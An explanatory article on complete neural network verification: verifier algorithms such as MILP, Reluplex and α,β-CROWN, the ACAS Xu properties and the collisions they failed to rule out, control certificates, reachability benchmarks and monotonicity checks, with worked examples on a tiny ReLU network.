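# What complete verification can and cannot certify about the behaviour of AI systems

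## What a complete verifier does

Neural network verification means proving mathematical statements about trained neural networks. A typical statement is "for every input in this set, the output meets this condition", where the set holds far too many inputs to try one by one. Given a network and a statement, a verification tool searches for either a proof of the statement or an input that breaks it. The field comes from formal methods, the older practice of proving programs and circuits correct. It has grown quickly since 2017, when a tool first handled networks with a few hundred neurons. The usual motivation is safety in uses such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output on a rare input can do serious harm.

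Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches an answer, which makes it the strongest tool of this kind for anyone who wants guarantees about AI systems. It is easy to overrate, though, because the guarantee covers only the exact statement that someone wrote down.

### Networks, specifications and answers

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b using a table of weights A and a list of offsets b, and passes each number in the result through a simple function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its input z is positive and "off" when z is negative. Training sets the weights and offsets, and afterwards the network is a fixed function N.

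Having a network's weights is very different from knowing what function it computes. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two tiny networks with the same layout. The first has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the maximum too, but nobody can tell from reading the weights how far it strays from the maximum, or where. Almost every trained network is like the second one.

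A specification pairs a set X of inputs with a condition Y on the outputs. The verification question is whether the output N(x) satisfies Y for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X for which N(x) violates Y.

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and an output that adds them up:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let X be the unit square, with both inputs running from 0 to 1, and let the claim be f ≤ 1. The claim is true, and the bound is tight because f equals 1 along the whole top edge, where x₂ = 1.

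*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) puts all such questions into a single standard form. If the condition is a linear inequality on the outputs, one more layer can compute the margin by which it holds, here 1 − f, and the question becomes whether the minimum of that margin over X is negative. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" can also be encoded as extra layers. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If it is positive, the property holds throughout X by at least that margin.

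A verifier is sound if, rounding errors aside, it never reports that a specification holds when it does not. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, settles every query in its class with a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) models a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for no verdict. A complete verifier never returns 0 in this model, but actual tools do because the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so users set a time limit. A query that hits the limit is called a timeout and is not evidence for either answer.

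Such limits shape much of the field's practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that has run rival tools on shared sets of problems since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a timeout. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

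Incomplete verifiers are also sound, but they check an overestimate of the network's possible outputs. If the overestimate includes outputs that violate the property, they cannot determine whether the network can produce any of those outputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a complete verifier under a time limit also resolves only a fraction of its queries. A longer limit lets it resolve more, whereas extra time does not help an incomplete method that has finished without a verdict.

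Testing is weaker still. The claim f ≤ 0.999, for example, is false only in a thin strip along the top edge that covers about 0.05 percent of the square. A thousand random test points will all miss the strip about 61 percent of the time. A complete verifier returns a point in it, such as (0.5, 1), where f = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Attacks that follow the network's gradients toward bad outputs find such points much faster than random sampling. But a failed attack proves nothing, and Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that seemed effective until someone designed a better attack.

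Probabilistic guarantees lie in between. After a thousand random tests without a failure, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of inputs in the square break the claim. For the claim f ≤ 0.999, that conclusion is correct, but counterexamples still exist. The conclusion also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test points, which excludes those chosen by an adversary or encountered on an unusual day on the road. A complete verifier makes no assumption about how likely any input is.

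### Local robustness, the usual specification

Most published verification work concerns one specification, local robustness. It is defined for a particular input x*, such as an image, and a small number ε. The set X contains every input that differs from x* by at most ε in each coordinate. The condition Y is that the network's label stays the same, meaning that the output for that label remains larger than every other output. Researchers study local robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the network gives a different label.

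Tjeng and colleagues took a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38 percent of the test images. For all the others it proved that none exists, which no number of failed attacks could have shown.

Local robustness is a popular specification largely because there are few alternatives. Stating that an image classifier is correct would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about images and text in general. These inputs contain so many numbers that it is often impossible to specify what the network should compute, whereas local robustness can always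 be defined.

A local robustness certificate has several limits. If the network mislabels x* and gives the same wrong label to every input within ε, a definition that compares the network only with itself still counts it as robust. Tjeng and colleagues compare with the true label instead, which removes the problem for images that a person has already labelled. Each certificate also covers only the immediate surroundings of one input, so certificates for a whole test set don't apply to a new camera frame unless it happens to fall within ε of a test input. Small changes in raw numbers are also a poor match for the changes that matter in use. A digit rotated by ten degrees looks the same to a reader, but many of its pixels change by far more than ε.

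Local robustness also concerns one run of the network at a time, measured against a fixed reference. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses global robustness, which compares the outputs on pairs of nearby inputs and so needs two runs in the same statement. Properties that compare outputs across two or more inputs or networks are called relational. Until recently, they were difficult to verify partly because of notation. VNN-LIB, the specification language most tools read, could constrain only the inputs and outputs of a single network when Alberti and colleagues wrote. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports several networks and nonlinear operations, and Ladner and colleagues report that the competing tools could handle most of the problems written in it.

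### Proof by cases

The crudest way to try to prove f ≤ 1 over infinitely many points is to use interval arithmetic. The inputs to the two neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. On the unit square each of them ranges from −1 to 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but too weak to prove f ≤ 1, because interval arithmetic allows z₁ and z₂ to take their largest values together, whereas z₁ = 1 only at the corner (1, 1), where z₂ = 0.

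The loss of precision compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the sharper bounds inside a six-layer network with interval bounds, the limits on its output moved by as much as 792 (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

The exact route is to split on the neurons. Each is either on or off, which gives four cases:

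| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Part of the square | f becomes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | 2x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ x₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₂ − x₁ | 1 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the square and f never exceeds 1 in any of them, so the claim is proved.

The same method works for a ReLU network of any size. An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU neuron is on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once the pattern is fixed, every layer is linear (up to constants), so the whole network is too. The condition that a neuron is in its specified state is a linear inequality in the network's inputs. Maximising a linear function subject to these inequalities is a linear program, which solvers have handled efficiently for decades. There are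 finitely many patterns, so checking them all is a complete method.

This method is impractical for all but very small networks, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Real tools avoid checking most of them, first by identifying neurons that never change state. If we restrict the example to x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, then z₂ is at least 0.2, so the second neuron is always on and only the first still needs a split. Neurons that are on for some inputs in X and off for others are *unstable*, and the verifier may have to split on each of them.

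### One binary variable per neuron

One way to organise the search is to hand it to an existing solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and industrial solvers for such programs are very good. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable neuron y = ReLU(z), with known limits l ≤ z ≤ u, by one variable a that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

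y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The variable a therefore selects which side of the case split applies, and the encoding is exact.

For f, with l = −1 and u = 1 at both neurons, the solver maximises y₁ + y₂ over the square and finds 1. Along the way it solves relaxed versions of the problem, in which a may take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible y is then (z + 1)/2, so the two neurons together give at most x₂ + ½, which reaches 1.5. With looser limits of l = −10 and u = 10, the encoding is still exact, but the relaxed maximum rises to 10.5, a bound that is almost useless to the solver before it starts to split.

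Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on one MNIST classifier. They normally compute the limits for the small neighbourhood being checked, using fast interval arithmetic first and then linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undetermined. When they computed the limits over all valid images instead, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from about 2 to about 650.

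The encoding is still in use. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, start a solver from the search tree and extra constraints left over from an earlier, similar query. This saved time in most of their experiments and let the solver settle some queries that it could not finish from scratch within the time limit. They used an open-source solver that they do not regard as state of the art, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the leading verifiers would gain.

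### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) started instead from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver decides whether a set of constraints has a solution by combining a logical search over cases with a specialised procedure for the arithmetic. The verifier encodes the search for a counterexample as constraints. If they are unsatisfiable, the property holds, and if they are satisfiable, the solver returns an input that breaks it.

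The arithmetic procedure is the simplex method, which keeps a tentative value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex extends it to ReLUs by representing each neuron with two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and temporarily allowing values that violate the ReLU function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output equals its input on the interval from 0 to 1. They ask whether the output can be at least 0.5. The algorithm sets every value to zero and then raises the output to 0.5. This forces one neuron's outgoing value up to 0.5 while its incoming value is still 0, so the two no longer match. Raising the incoming value to 0.5 makes them match but violates the equation that ties the neuron to the network's input. Raising the network's input to 0.5 satisfies that equation too, and the search ends with a valid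 solution without any case splits.

Repairs can repeat without making progress, so after five repairs to the same neuron Reluplex splits it into its on and off cases. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to fix all the rest as on or off. They gave eight simple queries on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to several solvers, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight. Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser, answered three quickly and timed out whenever it had to split cases.

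Reluplex itself is obsolete, but later tools keep parts of its approach. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou 2.0 measures the total mismatch across the ReLU pairs and reduces it. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible and never tries them again.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Bunel and colleagues noticed that Reluplex and competing methods were all versions of branch and bound, a technique long known in optimisation research. The verifier computes a guaranteed bound over the whole input set and stops if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each half, drops any half that is settled and continues with the rest. Methods differ in how they split the problem, how they compute bounds and which piece they take next.

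The tool that placed first in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, does the bounding by bound propagation, the layer-by-layer computation of guaranteed limits. It avoids the weakness of intervals by carrying linear functions of the input through the network in place of plain numbers. For an unstable neuron with limits l < 0 < u it uses

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The tool starts at the output and replaces the ReLUs with these lines, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs are left. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial co-written by developers of the tool, compares the amount of computation to that of one backward pass in training.

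In the example, the upper lines are (z₁ + 1)/2 and (z₂ + 1)/2. Their sum is x₂ + ½, because x₁ cancels out, so the bound is 1.5. This is better than the 2 from intervals but still not enough, so the tool has to branch. Suppose it splits on the first neuron. In the "off" half, f is just ReLU(z₂), which is at most 1, so that half is finished. In the "on" half, the bound is still 1.5. Splitting that half on the second neuron leaves 2x₂ − 1 in one case and x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the other, both at most 1. The proof needs three final cases, while plain enumeration needed four. On a real network with thousands of neurons, closing a branch early can remove an enormous number of patterns.

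The α in the tool's name is the slope of the lower line. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. For a lower bound on f, taking α = 1 at both neurons gives 2x₂ − 1, which can be as low as −1. Taking α = 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum. The tool tunes these slopes by gradient ascent and can stop at any point with a valid bound.

The β lets bound propagation use the inequality that comes with each split. Plain bound propagation can replace a split neuron by its linear case, but it cannot use that inequality. If x₁ is restricted to the range from 0.6 to 1, both neurons of f are still unstable, yet the case "first off, second on" is impossible, since x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0.6 makes x₁ + x₂ at least 1.2. A verifier that does not detect this may keep computing bounds for a region that contains no points.

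*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to move constraints into the function to be minimised. The impossible case requires z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, so for any β ≥ 0 the term β(z₁ − z₂) is at most zero, and adding it to f gives a lower bound on f. But z₁ − z₂ equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.2 here. The lower bound on f is therefore at least 0.2β, however large β is, so the case must be empty. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this addition, splitting on ReLUs gives a complete verifier. Without it, bound propagation plus splitting is incomplete unless a slower linear-programming solver checks for empty cases.

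The gain in speed comes from using a graphics processor, which can compute crude bounds for thousands of branches at once. On 100 robustness queries about small colour images, with a limit of one hour each, an older verifier that solved a linear program in every branch averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches per query, and timed out on 36 percent. The best version of β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 branches, and timed out on 3 percent.

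Branching also increases the number of queries that end in a verdict. On one small MNIST network, bound propagation alone certified 16.0 percent of 1,000 images, and the full method certified 69.9 percent. Attacks had shown that no method could certify more than 84.2 percent, so the full method left about 14 percent of the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

In normal use, as Li and colleagues describe it, the tool first runs a gradient attack, since finding a counterexample settles the question with little computation. Then it tries one pass of bound propagation without any splitting. It starts branch and bound only if both fail, and runs further attacks on the smaller pieces along the way. If the time budget runs out first, it returns "unknown".

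Better bounds can also reduce the need for branching. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps the branch-and-bound framework of α,β-CROWN but computes the bounds differently. On its benchmarks, the new bounds without branching outperform two strong verifiers that use branching.

A verifier can also split the input set instead of the neurons. Li and colleagues do this for control problems, where the network takes only a few physical quantities as input. In the example, restricting the input to the top half of the square lowers the bound on f from 1.5 to 4/3, and restricting it to the top quarter lowers the bound to 6/5. Yet no finite number of cuts proves f ≤ 1. In any box that contains the corner (0, 1), however small, the first neuron is still unstable and its upper line lies slightly above the true value, so the bound stays slightly above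 1. A modest number of cuts is enough to prove f ≤ 1.1. Splitting on neurons proves both claims, because it ends in cases where the linear function is exact.

That exactness depends on the ReLU. Functions such as tanh, GELU and softmax cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces, and the last two are common in language models. α,β-CROWN supports all three and remains sound, and splitting the problem into smaller parts still tightens the bounds, but the argument that the search must end no longer applies.

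## Operating rules over whole regions of input

Engineers can often state in advance what a controller must do in a whole class of situations. A collision-avoidance system, for instance, must order a turn whenever another aircraft is close, dead ahead and approaching. A specification of this kind has the form

if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input xᵢ, then C·N(x) ≤ d,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the range for each input, and C and d set linear limits on the outputs. More complicated rules join several such conditions with "or".

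A verifier checks an operating rule exactly as it checks local robustness, but the rule is not tied to a data point, because the right answer comes from knowledge of the task. Checking the rule can therefore expose a network that is consistently wrong throughout a region. Each input must have a meaning by itself, so such rules can be written for inputs like distance and speed but not for individual pixels.

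Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins in which networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the specifications require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's queries.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known operating rules concern ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turn advisories to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the advisories offline and stored them in a large table, and a later proposal used neural networks to compress the table by a factor of 1,000 (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). Verification researchers have studied an early prototype of those networks since Katz and colleagues used them to test the verifier Reluplex.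 Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The system picks one according to the previous advisory (five options) and the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five inputs:

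- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong ones of 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

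Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Two of them are:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In words | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not clear of conflict |
| ρ | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ | any | at least 3.10 |
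| v_own | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| v_int | at most 60 | at least 960 |
| Condition on outputs | clear-of-conflict score ≤ 1,500 | clear-of-conflict score is not the lowest |

The inequalities guarantee less than the verbal descriptions of the properties suggest. Property 1 limits one score but does not determine which advisory is chosen, since another score could be lower. Property 3 rules out flying straight but allows a turn in either direction. Its limit on ψ also covers only one side of a head-on approach. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder that deviates slightly to the other side has a ψ near −3.14, and the property does not apply to it.

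The regions are also smaller than they look. By volume, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the range in which the system must operate, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. Each region still contains infinitely many inputs, and a dangerous region can matter more than its share of the volume, but ten such rules leave nearly all of the operating range without any requirement.

Ladner and colleagues report that solving times in 2017 ranged from seconds to days and that some queries never finished. The yearly competition now runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA-List) and Vibecheck settled all of them. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT's slowest query took about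 25 seconds and Vibecheck's about 18, and both tools finished most queries in under five seconds. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, so the speedup since 2017 is partly due to hardware.

The properties held in 139 queries and failed in 47. Of the failures, 39 were of property 2, which covers the same inputs as property 1 and requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory never get the worst score. Property 3 failed on only three networks, which the system uses when the last advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. Flying straight on may be reasonable in that situation, in which case the rule is too broad and the networks are fine. A counterexample shows that a network and a rule conflict, but a person has to decide which to change.

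By now ACAS Xu is an easy test for general-purpose verifiers. Newer benchmarks reuse the networks for relational properties such as monotonicity.

### Output conditions with curves in them

Linear limits on the outputs are not always enough. Operators of electricity grids regularly solve an optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can predict the solution much faster, but its prediction has to respect the physics of the grid. The power that flows along a line from point i to point j, for example, is

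p = g·vᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ·(g·cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) + b·sin(δᵢ − δⱼ)),

where v and δ are the voltage magnitudes and phase angles at the two ends and g and b are constants of the line. No set of linear inequalities on the predicted voltages and angles captures this exactly.

The ml4acopf benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, solves the problem by building the physics into the network. The first part of each network is an ordinary ReLU predictor. The second part uses squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids to compute how badly the prediction violates a constraint. The specification then needs only a simple limit on the last output, requiring the worst violation to stay within a tolerance for every pattern of electricity demand near a given one. The four kinds of constraint require that power balances at every node, lines carry no more than their limit, and generators and voltages stay within their ranges.

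These networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and between 22 and 402 of their inputs can vary. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 queries, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for 6. Vibecheck settled 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.

The tools are still not complete on such queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks, and nnenum, which did not enter this benchmark, has the same guarantee. These guarantees, like that of α,β-CROWN, don't extend to curved functions such as sines and cosines.

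In theory the loss is small, since cutting the input set into ever smaller boxes still proves any property that holds with some margin. But with hundreds of inputs, that can take far too many boxes. The 68 verdicts depended on good bounds, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the bounds will be good enough for another grid.

A newer alternative is to write the nonlinear condition in the specification itself, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows. α,β-CROWN returned a verdict on all 50 queries of a new adaptive cruise control benchmark that exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

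### Collisions in spite of the proofs

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but collisions do not appear in any of the ten properties. Bak and Tran set out to prove that aircraft following the prototype's advisories never come too close. They chose assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, advisories followed instantly and exactly, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They defined an unsafe state as a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. Their search usually found a path to such a state in less than a minute.

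These results don't contradict the earlier proofs. Property 3 holds on all five networks that the system uses for aircraft at the same altitude, but it applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more. At that speed they come within 500 feet in about 0.7 seconds, and even a strong turn shifts an aircraft sideways by only about 15 feet in that time. A network can therefore satisfy the property in encounters where no advisory could keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

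Each property concerns a single evaluation of a single network. In flight, the advisory changes the aircraft's heading and therefore its position, and a second later the system evaluates a network again, possibly a different one. Whether the aircraft collide depends on this whole sequence. Single-step rules could guarantee that no collision occurs only if obeying each one led to a state where another applied, until the aircraft were clear. The ten properties do not connect in this way, and they leave out the physics needed to work out where a turn leads.

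Bak and Tran search backwards from near-collisions. They round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that each network acts like a large lookup table. They divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set and each possible last advisory, they compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then run the networks on the grid points in that earlier set and keep only the points where the system would have given that advisory. They repeat this step until no predecessors remain, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. If they reach that distance, they have found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near-collision.

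Rounding changes the system, so they replay each such encounter without it. If the collision disappears, they refine the grid and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a collision in the original system or with a safety proof for a rounded version. That proof doesn't cover the original networks, so the aircraft would have to run the rounded version to benefit from it.

In one encounter that Bak and Tran found, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a more troubling encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into it, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, just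 as θ jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump is the cause.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. The search also proved, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

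These findings concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence about the system in service. But researchers had by then spent five years proving properties of the same networks, which makes the findings strong evidence about the method.

### Certificates that chain

Control engineers have long had a way to make single-step conditions add up to a guarantee for all time. Let x be the state of the system, π(x) the controller's action and g a model of the physics, so that the next state is x⁺ = g(x, π(x)). A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that works like a height above the target state x*. It must satisfy

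V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

If the last condition holds at every state with V(x) < c, a system that starts in that region never leaves it. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state moves steadily towards the target.

Sometimes it is enough to stay out of trouble. Suppose h(x) ≤ 0 describes the allowed states. A safety certificate is a function B that meets two conditions:

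if B(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The second condition is forward invariance. A system that starts with B ≤ 0 keeps B ≤ 0 at every later step, so by the first condition it never enters a forbidden state.

The conditions for both kinds of certificate involve only one step of the system, so a verifier can check them. The developers join the controller, the model and the certificate function into one network whose outputs include B(x), h(x) and B(x⁺). A counterexample is a state with B(x) ≤ 0 that breaks one of the conditions. The input set is a box that contains the whole state space of interest.

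A toy system shows how this works and what it depends on. Let the state be one number x, the action u = −0.5x, and the model x⁺ = x + u. Then x⁺ = 0.5x, and V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.5. If a gust can add up to 0.1 at each step, the Lyapunov condition fails near zero, because the gust can push the state away from the target. The region |x| ≤ 1 is still invariant, since every state in it moves to one with |x| ≤ 0.6. But if the real motor is five times as strong as the model assumes, then x⁺ = −1.5x, and the state overshoots zero and lands farther away at each step. The certificate is still correct for the model, but it does not hold for the real system.

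Two benchmarks in the report by Ladner and colleagues test such certificates. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a Lyapunov condition holds for a controller of a simplified quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and its combined network has six inputs and only 275 parameters. Each query covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80 queries, of which 68 hold and 12 fail. No other tool proved any of the 68, although PyRAT easily handled ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters. The benchmark models the physics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion. To extend the guarantee to those equations, let alone to a real drone, someone would have to bound the approximation error and show that V still decreases despite it.

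The cersyve benchmark checks safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2026 it had 12 networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12, finding six certificates valid and six invalid.

### Following the loop forward

Certificate functions are often hard to find, and the main alternative is reachability analysis. It starts from a set of possible initial states and computes, for each control step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. At each step, the tool bounds the controller's output over the current set, then uses the differential equations for the physical system to bound where it can go before the controller's next action. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe over the period the calculation covers. A simulated run that enters a forbidden region disproves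 the safety claim.

Errors compound from step to step. In the toy system, if x starts between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that does not track how the action depends on the state can conclude only that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the tool's range has grown to ±58, while the true range has shrunk to ±0.001. Practical tools therefore use formulas that relate the action to the state, and they split the initial set into pieces when the formulas become too imprecise.

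Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four such tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. Some typical outcomes:

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | Reach a target height within 5 seconds and stay there | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach reached no verdict |
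| Airplane | Keep position and angles within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | CORA proved it for starting ranges cut to 40 percent in each dimension |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled the full problem |

Cutting each of the cart-pole's four starting ranges to 40 percent of its width leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume of starting states. For docking, JuliaReach found a proof once the range of starting velocities was halved.

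One of the 12 benchmarks is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each, and the aircraft must stay out of the collision zone for ten seconds. The requirement covers every acceleration a pilot may choose in response to an advisory, but the tools checked only pilots who always choose the middle option or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle option, they proved safety for initial vertical speeds of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and found collisions at −25.5 and −28.5. With the worse option, only −19.5 was safe. The proofs don't cover a pilot who varies the response from one second to the next.

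The assumed timing of the control loop can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, using a model in which the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, and under that assumption the same network misses the target.

The controllers in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than in many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues reused the benchmarks from 2025 on the same hardware. Some proofs became several times faster, but the set of problems the tools could settle barely changed.

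## Monotonicity

An operating rule limits a network's output for one input at a time, but many expectations are about how the output should change when the input does. A bank expects that a higher income, all else equal, will not lower an applicant's credit score, and an insurer expects that an extra accident will not lower a driver's premium.

A network f with one output is monotone in input i over a domain D if, for every x and x′ in D,

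if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all other j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the output should fall as the input rises, the same definition applies to −f.

For database queries, monotonicity is a logical requirement. Before running a query, a database estimates how many rows the query will return, and some systems use a neural network for this. Loosening a filter from "age under 30" to "age under 40" cannot reduce the number of rows, so if the network's estimate drops, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

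Rules like this are attractive because they can be written without knowing the correct output. A bank has no formula for an applicant's correct score, but it can say how two applicants' scores should compare. Monotonicity alone is a weak requirement, though. A network that always outputs 7 is monotone in every input, so a certificate of monotonicity is useful only alongside evidence that the network is accurate.

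The small network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is monotone in x₂ over the unit square but not in x₁. Its output falls from 0.5 at (0, 0.5) to 0.3 at (0.2, 0.5). The counterexample is the pair of points, because neither output is wrong by itself.

### Two copies of one network

To check monotonicity with a tool that accepts only one network, the user combines two copies of the network into one and feeds x to the first copy and x′ to the second. Linear constraints relate the inputs, here x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x₂ = x′₂. A final layer computes f(x′) − f(x), and the verifier checks whether this difference can be negative, which is an ordinary query about the combined network.

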